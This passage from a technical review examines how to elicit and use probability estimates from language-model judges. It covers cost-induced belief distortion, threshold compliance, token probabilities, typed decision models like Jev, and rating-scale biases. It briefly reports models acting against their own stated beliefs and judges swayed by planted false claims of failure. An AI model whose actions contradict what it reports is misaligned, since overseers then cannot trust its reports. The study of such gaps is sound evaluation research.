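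The researchers first asked for this probability five times, in a context that mentioned no actions or costs, and took the average as the model's reference belief. Then, in a new context, they gave the model the same description with a decision to make, and asked for a probability and an action together. In the student's case, unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000, so the model should offer support whenever the probability of dropout was above 9%. The experiment used five pairs of costs, which gave thresholds from 9% to 91%, and eight framings that presented the same costs differently, for example as an insurance policy or a bet. Each decision was repeated once, for a total of 16,000 prompts per prompting style.

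Two measures distinguish errors in a model's beliefs from errors in its decisions. Belief distortion error is the average absolute difference between the reference belief and the probability that the model gives with its decision. Belief-conditional decision error is the share of decisions that contradict the probability in the same response. Suppose a model's reference belief for the student is 5%. If it gives 15% after seeing the consequences and offers support, its belief has shifted by 10 percentage points, but its decision is consistent with the new probability. If it still gives 5% but offers support anyway, its belief hasn't changed, but its decision contradicts the probability it gave.

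Some distortion would appear even if costs had no effect, because a model that answers the same question twice may give two different probabilities. Write σ_C for the standard deviation of the probabilities that accompany decisions, and σ_A for that of the single answers behind the reference belief. If only noise separates the two, the expected error is

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

The 5 is there because the reference belief averages five answers. The researchers then remove the noise from the measured error:

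excess = √(error² − floor²)

If both standard deviations are 0.10, for instance, the floor is 0.087, and a measured error of 0.20 leaves an excess of 0.18.

When the models answered directly, the excess was 0.16 to 0.24. When they were asked to reason first or shown a worked example, it was 0.10 to 0.27. A shift of 0.20 can lower a probability from 0.30 to 0.10, which reverses a threshold-based decision if a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm.

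The experiment shows that the probability a small model gives while making a decision can differ a lot from the one it gives when nothing depends on it. It doesn't show that the models adjusted their probabilities to suit an action they favoured, because the measure ignores direction and the models may just have become erratic. The decision prompts also differed from the reference prompts in more than the costs, since they named two actions and often set up a scenario such as a trade.

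A model can also report something correctly and then act against it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example: in three cases, a model in a simple maze correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into it anyway.

### Training models to keep the two apart

Yamin and colleagues then tried to correct both faults through training. Each training example repeated the model's own reference belief, followed by the action that the threshold formula gives for that belief. Because the examples never used the true outcomes, they trained the models for consistency rather than accuracy.

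Training on short answers cut the excess distortion to between 0.02 and 0.12. It also reduced the share of contradictory decisions for every model, which had been between a quarter and a half before training. But when the test framed costs in a way the training had left out, 16–43% of decisions were still wrong. Training the models to write out the calculation worked better on familiar framings, where the three strongest models were wrong less than 2% of the time. On unfamiliar framings, three of the six models did worse than they had before training, when they were simply prompted to reason. The models' beliefs stayed fairly stable under new framings, but after short-answer training, distortion was two to three times as high in subjects the training had not covered.

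A further test replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about how many minutes the intervention takes. The models had to say what was missing, if anything. Without training, models that answered directly were right 11–43% of the time, below the 50% they would have scored by always replying that nothing was missing. Short-answer training raised this to at least 85%. But the models that learned to spot missing costs were worse at making decisions when the prompt included both costs. Five of the six models did best when one trained copy checked the prompt and another made the decision.

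An evaluator who can run a line of code doesn't need this training. A simpler remedy is to ask for the probability separately and put it through the formula, which is how the researchers found the "correct" action. Decisions made this way can't contradict the reference belief, but they could still be bad. The study doesn't report whether the reference beliefs were closer to the truth than the distorted ones.

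### Stating the threshold instead of the costs

A prompt could leave out the consequences and state only the threshold, for example by telling the judge to answer "unsafe" if the probability is above 20%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested such a rule on questions of fact. The prompt told a model to answer only if the probability that its answer was correct exceeded a stated threshold, and otherwise to abstain. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

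In one test, the prompt gave a model its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, so the model didn't have to estimate anything. It only had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. With a probability of 70%, for example, it should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. Moon measured how much the chance of giving the answer fell when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, for probabilities of 60–85%, where the right choice changes. From this he subtracted the fall for probabilities of 20%, 40% and 95%, where the right choice stays the same. A model that applied the rule perfectly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The average score was 0.037.

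Part of the problem was that two of the four model families gave their own assessment of their answers about as much weight as the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.18, which is still low. Two models with 14 billion parameters did better with the question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but on only 20 questions.

The models' ordinary answers were just as insensitive to the threshold. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. A developer who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that the models were following the rule cautiously. Even the two models that did better in the first test abstained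 only about 3 points more often at the higher threshold.

Stronger models follow such instructions much better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models the same decisions in three equivalent forms: a probability threshold, a pair of error costs, and a bet. For example, a threshold of 33% is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to betting at odds of 2 to 1. The decisions included whether to test a patient for kidney disease and whether to vote out a suspected werewolf in a party game. Smolin and Wilder inferred the threshold each model actually used from its choices. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, came closest to the stated thresholds, and its own threshold changed little with the form of the question. Weaker models' thresholds were further from the stated ones and depended on the wording. These models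 often needed a higher probability before acting when the action was a bet.

This fits the triage experiments, where several reasoning models closely followed stated cost ratios. So with the best current models, inability to apply the rule is a weaker reason for keeping it outside the model. An outside rule is still easier to check, and it works equally well with the small, cheap models that people often use to judge text in bulk.

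### People also adjust their probabilities

In the human version of this problem, which psychologists call value-induced bias, people distort a probability to justify the decision they want to make. Levy and Hershey (2008), in *Value-Induced Bias in Medical Decision Making*, tested for it in volunteers recruited online, not physicians. The volunteers imagined that they had a serious illness with two possible diagnoses, and that a treatment had the same "small probability" of success for either one. The study randomly assigned them to put a number on that probability before or after learning the diagnosis. Those who estimated it before the diagnosis had no decision to justify yet, like a model that gives its reference belief before being told the consequences.

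In the first study, everyone learned that they had the more serious disease, which was meant to make treatment the obvious choice. The two groups gave the same probability on average. In the second study, the disease was less serious and the choice was close. The link between wanting the treatment and believing in it was stronger among those who already knew the diagnosis. Levy and Hershey conclude that people may distort probabilities when the choice is close but not when it is clear-cut, which makes sense because nobody needs to exaggerate the odds to justify an obvious choice.

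The shifts that Gupta and colleagues found on HarmBench were also largest for borderline answers. This isn't strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because borderline answers are closest to the threshold, so their verdicts would flip most often no matter what moved it.

Evidence from practising physicians is harder to interpret. In *Relation of Physicians' Predicted Probabilities of Pneumonia to Their Utilities*, Heckerling, Tape and Wigton (1992) studied 52 physicians who ordered chest X-rays for 886 emergency patients with fever or breathing problems. Before seeing each X-ray, the physician estimated the probability of pneumonia. The physicians also rated, from −50 to +50, how bad it would be to miss a case and to order an unnecessary X-ray. Those who minded a missed case more, relative to an unnecessary X-ray, tended to give lower estimates on average (correlation −0.30).

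If fear of missing a case inflated the estimates, the correlation should be positive. It was negative, probably because the study included only patients whose physician had ordered an X-ray. Physicians who dread missing a case also order X-rays for lower-risk patients, which lowers their average estimate even if every estimate is honest. The correlation may therefore reflect physicians' thresholds for ordering X-rays rather than any distortion of their beliefs.

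Physicians overestimate probabilities in general. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a survey in which 553 medical practitioners estimated probabilities for four clinical scenarios. Most of the estimates were far too high. The paper suggests that the practitioners may have included the harm of a missed diagnosis in their estimates. A physician who says "50%" may mean that the disease is worth treating, not that half of such patients have it. We can't tell from the survey whether this hypothesis is right or the practitioners simply made errors. If it is right, a threshold that also allows for the harm of a missed diagnosis would count it twice.

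Nixon and colleagues propose separating the probability from the consequences by asking how bad one error must be, relative to the other, to justify treatment at that probability. In one of their cases, a woman without symptoms has bacteria in her urine and about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics are worth giving only if failing to treat her is at least (1 − 0.06)/0.06, or about 16, times as bad as treating her unnecessarily. The physician can then debate whether it is that much worse without changing the 6% estimate.

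### Keeping the consequences out of the prompt

An evaluator can act on this evidence by asking for the estimate in a separate context, leaving costs, thresholds and consequences out of that context, and applying the threshold in code. Researchers have tested some of these measures much more than others.

A separate context also keeps out material unrelated to the consequences. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), information about an earlier evaluation, such as a previous score, can shift a judge's rating. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect on the one combination of model and task where these remedies were tested. If warnings don't help, it is safer to remove the information. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a similar problem in judges that inspect the work of AI agents. A note asserting that the work contained a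 failure moved the judge far more than a note asking it to check for one. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success.

The evidence for leaving out the costs is only indirect. Yamin and colleagues showed that small models give different probabilities when the prompt includes a decision and its costs, but not that the probabilities given without them are better. The triage experiments asked for probabilities without mentioning costs, and these ranked patients very well, but the experiments did not also collect probabilities with the costs stated. A direct test would repeat the stakes-signalling experiment on a frontier model, ask for a probability as well as a verdict, and compare both with known answers. It would also need a control prompt with two neutral sentences.

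Moon tested an outside rule. He asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers, and had a program give the answer only if the adjusted estimate exceeded the threshold. Unlike the models themselves, the program answered less often as the threshold rose, from 46% of questions at the 50% threshold to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It clearly scored better than a prompt offering the choice to abstain at the 50% threshold, but there was no clear difference at 75% and only a small advantage at 90%.

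The outside rule failed when Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that included many obscure subjects. The code applied the 75% threshold correctly, but the adjusted numbers were too high. As a result, the program answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had never answered.

None of these measures stops a judge from guessing the consequences. A model asked to estimate the probability that an answer is "unsafe" can infer that somebody may act on the number, and Gupta and colleagues count inferred consequences as a risk too. With separation, whoever sets the threshold may also be tempted to bias the result. If the developers of a chatbot see the estimates first, they can choose a threshold that their own model passes, so they should set it before the judge reads any answers.

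## Ways of getting a number from a language model

An evaluator can get an estimate from a language model by asking it to write a number or by reading the probabilities it computes for tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step of writing, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one token. The two methods can give very different estimates for the same model and the same case.

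### A number written in the answer

The simplest method is to ask the judge how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that an answer is unsafe. This takes one response and works with any model, including those whose developers don't release token probabilities.

The main weakness of written estimates is that models reuse a few round numbers. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) asked two open models how likely each of 3,228 intensive-care patients was to die in hospital. With the models' reasoning switched off, it compared the numbers they wrote with the probabilities they gave to the answer tokens.

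| Model and method | Distinct values | Patients given the most common value | Patients given one of the seven most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, written | 55 | 37.0% | 75.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, token probability | 1,375 | 2.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, written | 37 | 32.9% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, token probability | 137 | 2.3% | 14.0% |

Because gpt-oss-120b wrote the same number for about 1,200 patients, a hospital could not rank those patients, and moving the threshold past that number would change the decision for all of them at once. Even the token probabilities from Qwen3-14B took only 137 different values, probably because the software stored them at low numerical precision.

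The extra detail in a finer number could be noise, but Jang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of six open models on five medical datasets, in which written probabilities also separated patients by outcome less well than token probabilities. The gap was larger for smaller models and for rare outcomes.

Written numbers are also harder to improve through training. A medical record shows whether a patient died but not what the patient's risk was, so it gives the model no correct number to copy. But training on the same record can directly raise the probability the model assigns to the correct answer token.

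### The probability of the answer tokens

To use token probabilities, the evaluator asks a question that the judge can answer in one word, such as "Is this answer unsafe? Reply YES or NO", and reads the probabilities at the point where the reply begins. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the formula for this estimate, which Wienholt and colleagues also used for medical images:

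p = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

P(YES) is the total probability of all the tokens that count as a yes, such as "YES" and "Yes", and P(NO) is the same total for no. Suppose P(YES) is 0.24 and P(NO) is 0.56, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. The estimate is then 0.24/(0.24 + 0.56), or 30%, while the verdict would be "NO".

This method takes little compute because the model processes the prompt only once. But it requires access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide and others limit to the 20 most likely tokens.

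The division in the formula can also hide the fact that both words were unlikely. If P(YES) is 0.003 and P(NO) is 0.007, the estimate is still 30%, although the model was 99% likely to begin its reply with something else, such as a refusal. An evaluator should therefore check the total probability of the two words. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites evidence that the probabilities at the first token can disagree with the answer the model would go on to write.

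Token probabilities become much less useful if the model reasons before answering. When Jang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b reason first, it gave its preferred answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for all 3,228 patients, so the probability added almost nothing to the verdict. One reason is that 72% of the model's explanations ended with a conclusion such as "this patient is likely to die", which the answer token then repeated.

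Jang and colleagues tried to prevent this by training a model to write out the evidence for each outcome separately and then give its answer, with no conclusion in between. Its probabilities stayed graded, and its average calibration error across five datasets was 83% lower than that of a competing method based on language models. However, the training also used patients' actual outcomes, so the two-sided format may not account for all of the improvement. Without training, instructing a model to weigh both sides made only a modest difference.

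### The mean over a rating scale

An evaluator can read token probabilities for a rating scale in the same way. Suppose a judge rates an answer from 1 to 5 and puts a probability of 0.45 on a rating of 3, 0.40 on 4 and 0.15 on 5. The most likely rating, or mode, is 3. The mean weights each rating by its probability:

3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.7

The table compares this answer (A) with two others.

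| Answer | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3 | 3.7 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 |
| C | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.675 | 5 | 3.7 |

Answers A and B both have a mode of 3, but the judge puts more probability above 3 than below it for A, and the reverse for B. The mean shows this difference.

G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text, used this kind of mean, but the early papers that recommended it did not compare it with the mode. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) made that comparison in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They used four judge models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, now well behind the frontier. Each judge compared pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, using three methods: rating each answer separately from 1 to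 9, rating both answers in a single prompt, and choosing the better answer. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, method and dataset.

Most of the gain seems to come from breaking ties. When GPT-4o rated answers separately on RewardBench, one of the two test sets, its modes tied on 17% of pairs. A tie earned half a point, while the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those pairs. Breaking ties therefore added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, of the total gain of 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. So the mean helps most when a judge has to rank answers of similar quality, and matters less when it only has to find the clearly bad ones.

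Asking for a short explanation before the rating made the distributions narrower, as reasoning did for the hospital patients. It also reduced the accuracy of the mean from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama and from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o. The explanations were brief and the models were older, so the result may not apply to today's reasoning models.

Answers A and C have the same mean, but C has a nearly one-in-three chance of the lowest rating. Wang and colleagues tested a risk-averse score that subtracts from the mean a measure of how far the ratings fall below it, which lowers A to 3.2 and C to 2.2. In their tests, this changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, but accuracy meant only identifying the answer people preferred. An evaluator worried about rare disasters could also set a threshold on the probability of the lowest ratings. The mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal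 to the step from 4 to 5, even if the rubric's steps aren't meant to be equal.

### The average of repeated samples

When reasoning leaves a model nearly certain of its answer, its remaining uncertainty shows up as different conclusions in different runs. Running the judge model several times and taking the share of "unsafe" replies, or the average rating, gives an estimate.

When an evaluator asks a model for the same estimate several times, the model needs to reason afresh each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An evaluator who repeated only the final question would miss that half of the variation.

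Estimating a probability from the share of repeated verdicts takes many runs. If a judge replies "unsafe" 30% of the time, the share of "unsafe" replies in n runs has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/n), which is 14 percentage points for 10 runs and still 5 points for 100. Ten runs can also produce only 11 different values. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, averaging yes-or-no predictions from gpt-oss-120b ranked patients better than a single written probability only once there were about 30 runs per patient.

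Many evaluators take a majority vote instead of an average, which throws away most of what they paid for. As Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out, a majority vote treats a 5–4 split the same as a 9–0 split. They had a judge compare two answers n times, with half the runs in each order, and counted the votes for the first answer (c₊), the votes for the second (c₋) and the ties. The strength of the preference is

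s = ½ log((c₊ + 1) / (c₋ + 1))

which is 0.09 for a 5–4 split and 1.15 for a 9–0 split. A small statistical model then turns s and the share of ties into probabilities that the first answer is better, that the second is better, and that they are equal. The researchers fitted its three parameters to examples with known answers.

They tested the method on eight datasets, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Going from 4 to 12 runs reduced the method's error on all eight but increased majority voting's error on six, which can happen when a judge's usual answer is wrong. Choosing the wrong answer counts as an error of 2, and confusing a tie with a preference counts as 1. On questions about factual accuracy, the new method's average error fell from 0.487 to 0.451, while majority voting's rose from 0.615 to 0.647. Some of the new method's advantage comes from the examples with known answers, which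 majority voting doesn't use.

Dadkhahi and colleagues also found that the judge should be allowed to declare a tie. On 336 pairs of answers that people considered equally good, this option reduced Gemini's bias toward the answer presented first from 14.5% to 3.1%. But the share of ties ranged from 12% to 38% across three slightly different prompts, so tie counts from different prompts are hard to compare.

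### Scores from pairwise comparisons

The statistical model in that study extends the Bradley-Terry model, which can also turn comparisons among many answers into a score for each. It gives every answer a strength, and assumes that answer i beats answer j with probability

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If three answers have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the first beats the second 67% of the time and the third 86%. The second beats the third 75% of the time. In practice, the evaluator starts with the wins and losses and uses software to find the strengths that make those results most probable.

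Some AI judges are more accurate when they compare two answers directly than when they rate each one separately. On RewardBench, GPT-4o picked the better answer 90.5% of the time with direct comparison and 88.0% with separate ratings. Smaller models did better with separate ratings. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, reached 79.3% with ratings and at most 74.2% with direct comparison.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, and each pair must be compared in both orders because judges often favour one position. That makes 9,900 calls to the judge, compared with 100 to rate every answer once. Many pairs can be skipped, as long as chains of comparisons still connect all the answers.

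A bigger problem for safety decisions is that the strengths are only relative. Multiplying all of them by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, so no particular value means "unsafe". If all hundred answers are dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets the highest strength. To apply a threshold, an evaluator has to include reference answers that people have already judged safe or unsafe.

The model can also fit badly. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, it gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning each comparison. An answer that never loses gets an infinite strength unless the evaluator adjusts the counts, so Dadkhahi and colleagues add 1 to each count.

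### Typed decision models

A typed decision model skips the text and returns only the probabilities. The company TypeSafe AI released the first commercial one, Jev, in September 2026. It called Jev a "System One" model, after Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, define such a model as one that takes a text, a question and a list of options, gives each option j a score zⱼ, and converts the scores into probabilities:

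pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σ exp(zₗ/T)

The sum runs over all the allowed answers, and the temperature, T, controls how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so refusals and other words get no probability.

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question that Jev can answer. "Choice" picks from a list, "Score" rates the text on a scale, and "Noul" estimates the probability that a statement is true. "Noul" is short for Bernoulli (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). One request can contain many questions, which Jev answers separately. TypeSafe recommends breaking a complex judgment into narrow questions and combining the answers in code.

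Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records Jev's answers about a customer whose payments kept failing. Jev gave a 97% probability that the billing team should handle the complaint and a 7% probability that the customer was asking for a refund. On a frustration scale from 0 (calm) to 3 (angry), it gave level 2, "frustrated", a probability of 0.66 and returned a score of 2.34. The score is again the probability-weighted mean, which implies that nearly all of the remaining 0.34 was on "angry".

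Jev also returns a "confidence" for Choice and Score questions. According to Brom and Weigang, this is (kp − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options and p is the probability of the likeliest one, so the confidence is not the same as p. *GLiDE* (2026), a design for this kind of model, gives the example of a damaged parcel, where a model might give a refund a probability of 0.64 and split the rest among three other actions. Jev's formula would then give a confidence of 0.52. A threshold calculated from error costs applies to the probability, 0.64, so it would be a mistake to use it on the confidence.

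Jev's main advantages are speed and price. It costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the launch announcement, gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, and most of the independent measurements that Tang and Zheng collected fall within that range. In one study of judging, Jev took 0.15 seconds per decision, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, and cost 0.36% as much.

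There is less evidence that the new design makes judgments more accurate. TypeSafe hasn't published how Jev works, but several open models of this type do something close to reading ordinary token probabilities. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), for example, gives each option a one-token label and computes probabilities over those labels alone. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release, and most did not compare against ordinary token probabilities. The few that did found no clear gain in accuracy from the typed design itself. One of them kept the underlying model, data and training budget the same, and both methods scored 76.1%.

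Almeida's claim that Jev "can't hallucinate" is true only in the sense that it can't return an option that isn't on the list. It can still choose the wrong one. Jev scored 14.6 percentage points below GPT-6 Astra on JudgeBench, a difficult test for judges, and 19.8 points below it on the hard pairs of another test. *ThinkJev* (2026) lists tasks for which a single pass is not enough, such as date arithmetic, counting items that meet certain conditions, and following chains of rules. It proposes accepting the quick answer when the model's confidence is high enough, and otherwise letting the model reason and then reading the probabilities again. *Decision Models* (2026) reports that at least one commercial service, StartLux AutoThink, also uses reasoning for selected questions. The wording of the options can also affect the answer, in typed models as in ordinary ones.

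Jev's numbers are also rounded. In 2.4 million answers, one study found only values from 0.01 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. If a missed case is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a case is 1/201, or about 0.5%. Even an answer of 0.01 is above that, so the rule would flag everything. Repeating a request also occasionally changes the result. In one test, 4 of 510 labels changed.

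### Whether the number reflects what the model acts on

A model could produce a sensible-looking probability that has little to do with its decisions. Two studies tested whether models' stated probabilities predict what the models do.

Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: the kidney disease and werewolf decisions described earlier, and the results of social science experiments. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a likelihood in five categories, and 13 asked for a decision. The researchers assumed that a model's 16 answers about a case all depend on a single hidden number, which they call a latent belief. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

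For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

They then measured how much of this predictive power a single written probability provides, by comparing how far each method's ranking accuracy rose above chance (50%). If all the other answers together gave 90% accuracy and the written probability alone gave 87%, the probability would provide 37/40, or about 93%, of the predictive power. For the best models the share was over 90%, so asking these models 15 more questions adds little. For weak models the share was much lower, and even the belief inferred from all their answers predicted their decisions less well.

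Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used a stricter test. If a stated probability reflects all of the model's information about a patient's condition, the model's decision should not help predict that condition any further. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of having a disease but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the disease turns out to be more common in the patients it diagnosed, the model used information that the 30% left out.

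The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks of 200 cases each. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate contexts, so neither could influence the other. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained information about the true diagnosis that the probability did not.

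The decision usually added only a little information to the stated probability. Using both reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5–6% for the other three models, though for two of those three the estimate was uncertain enough that the true average could be zero. Rounding may explain part of the missing information, since a model that writes "30%" for many different patients could still treat them differently. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't recover this information, which makes sense because recalibration gives every patient at 30% the same new number.

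Token probabilities can leave out information too. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on the internal activity of three open models as they judged answers to maths problems. When reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, using the classifier to choose which ones caught 1 to 23 percentage points more of the errors than using the models' own yes/no probabilities. But the classifier was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so some of its advantage may come from those marks rather than from the models' own assessments.

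In a second test, Yamin, Tang and colleagues checked whether decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. The decisions clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were consistent with a weaker version of this rule, and only Llama's decisions about children with fever violated it.

The models did worse when the researchers checked their probabilities against each other. If a model estimates a patient's risk at 30% with a certain symptom and 40% without it, its estimate of the overall risk has to lie between those two numbers. The models often broke rules of this kind, and the ones whose decisions best matched their probabilities were not necessarily the most consistent on this test.

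Passing these tests doesn't mean that a reported probability is correct or that it matches the judge's actual estimate. A judge that halved every probability before reporting it would still pass the tests of information and direction, and its AUROC would be unchanged. The evaluator could detect the halving only by comparing the estimates with known answers.

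## Biases that numerical answers bring with them

A judge that gives numbers can go wrong in ways that a judge giving verdicts cannot. It can favour certain numbers whatever it reads, use only part of the scale, or change its rating because the scale's numbering changed. Irrelevant cues, such as an emotional tone, can affect both numbers and verdicts.

### Rating sentences and marking exam answers

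*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated sentences on a numerical scale in one task and gave verdicts on exam answers in the other.

In the rating task, the models rated 501 sentences for sentiment, from negative to positive, and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence and 15 had rated each toxicity sentence, all from 1 to 7, and their average ratings served as the correct answers. The researchers combined the ten models with three prompts, from a bare instruction to a long guide with examples, and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), which gave 120 judge designs for each set of sentences. They converted all the ratings to the 1–7 scale before comparing them.

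On average, a design's mean rating was 0.11 points away from the human mean. Errors on individual sentences were larger, but ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low when averaged. For sentiment, the average bias was 0.07 points, while the average error on a single sentence was 0.37.

| | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a design's bias | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Designs with an average error per sentence above 0.5 | 3% | 83% |
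| Average change in bias from changing only the scale | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Average change in bias from changing only the prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average change in bias from changing only the model | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The judges did worse on toxicity, where the human raters also agreed less with each other. The judges still did far better than two widely used toxicity classifiers, whose ratings were 0.8 and 1.0 points too low on average.

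Much of the trouble with toxicity ratings came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which the judges' ratings were 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. A harmless sentence should get −3, which converts to 1 on a 1 to 7 scale. A judge that gives it 0, meaning that it contains nothing toxic, has in effect rated it 4. Changing only the scale could shift a judge's bias by as much as 0.93 points. When the −3 to 3 scale was excluded, the average effect of scale changes on toxicity ratings fell from 0.19 to 0.07.

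The two finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, did slightly better than the two coarser ones, with an average bias of 0.08 points instead of 0.15 and an average error per sentence of 0.44 instead of 0.55. But one of the coarser scales is the −3 to 3 scale, and leaving out its toxicity ratings would lower the coarser scales' average bias to about 0.10 at most. Most of the advantage in bias therefore comes from avoiding that scale, not from finer steps.

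The choice of prompt and scale also affected which model looked best. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with people in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale for toxicity, but came ninth out of ten in two others. A team that tests judge models with only one prompt and scale may choose a different model than it would have with another combination.

For the verdict task, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 difficult exam questions. Each judge read the question, Gemini's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether Gemini was right. Ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort were combined into 60 judge designs. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

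That average is less impressive than it looks, because the judges helped define what counted as accurate. When at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed about an answer, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth. They settled only the other 47 answers by hand. All the designs agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124, so the average accuracy had to be at least 90%, even if the majority was sometimes wrong.

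The designs differed much more in the kind of mistake they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes that involve passing a wrong answer rather than failing a right one. This share was 81% with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. On the 124 nearly unanimous answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by passing wrong answers, while three OpenAI models erred only by failing right ones. Gemini may have favoured answers from a related model.

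Mistakes were rare, though. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts. It passes about 17 wrong answers if its leniency is 81%, and about 11 if its leniency is 52%.

These results can't show whether ratings are more or less biased than verdicts. The judges rated sentences against the average opinion of a group of people, but they marked exam answers with the correct answer in front of them. The measures also differ, since the bias of 0.11 points is an error averaged over all sentences, while leniency describes only the mistakes. A fair comparison would need a rating and a verdict on the same items, and a threshold to turn the ratings into verdicts. The effect of a 0.11-point bias would then depend on how many items lie that close to the threshold.

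### Favourite numbers

Language models often repeat a few numbers, as gpt-oss-120b did when it gave 37% of hospital patients the same risk of dying. Many of those patients may have had similar risks, so the repetition alone doesn't prove that the model is biased towards that number. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) measured this bias without giving the models any text to judge. They asked each model to pick a random number from the rating scale and read the probability it gave to each number. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability.

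They then used these probabilities to correct the model's ratings. Write P(y) for the probability that the judge gives to rating y, R(y) for the probability of y when the model picks at random, and U for the equal share that each number should get. The corrected weight is

P(y) × (U / R(y))^λ

The researchers then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The exponent λ sets the strength of the correction, and they chose its value using examples people had already scored.

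Suppose a judge rates an answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with probabilities of 0.45 for a 3, 0.40 for a 4 and 0.15 for a 5. When asked to pick a number from the scale at random, it picks 4 with probability 0.40 and each other number with probability 0.15. Uniform picks would give each number a probability of 0.20, so with λ = 1 the correction halves the weight of 4 and multiplies the others by 4/3. The rating probabilities become 0.60 for a 3 and 0.20 each for a 4 and a 5, and the mean rating falls from 3.7 to 3.6.

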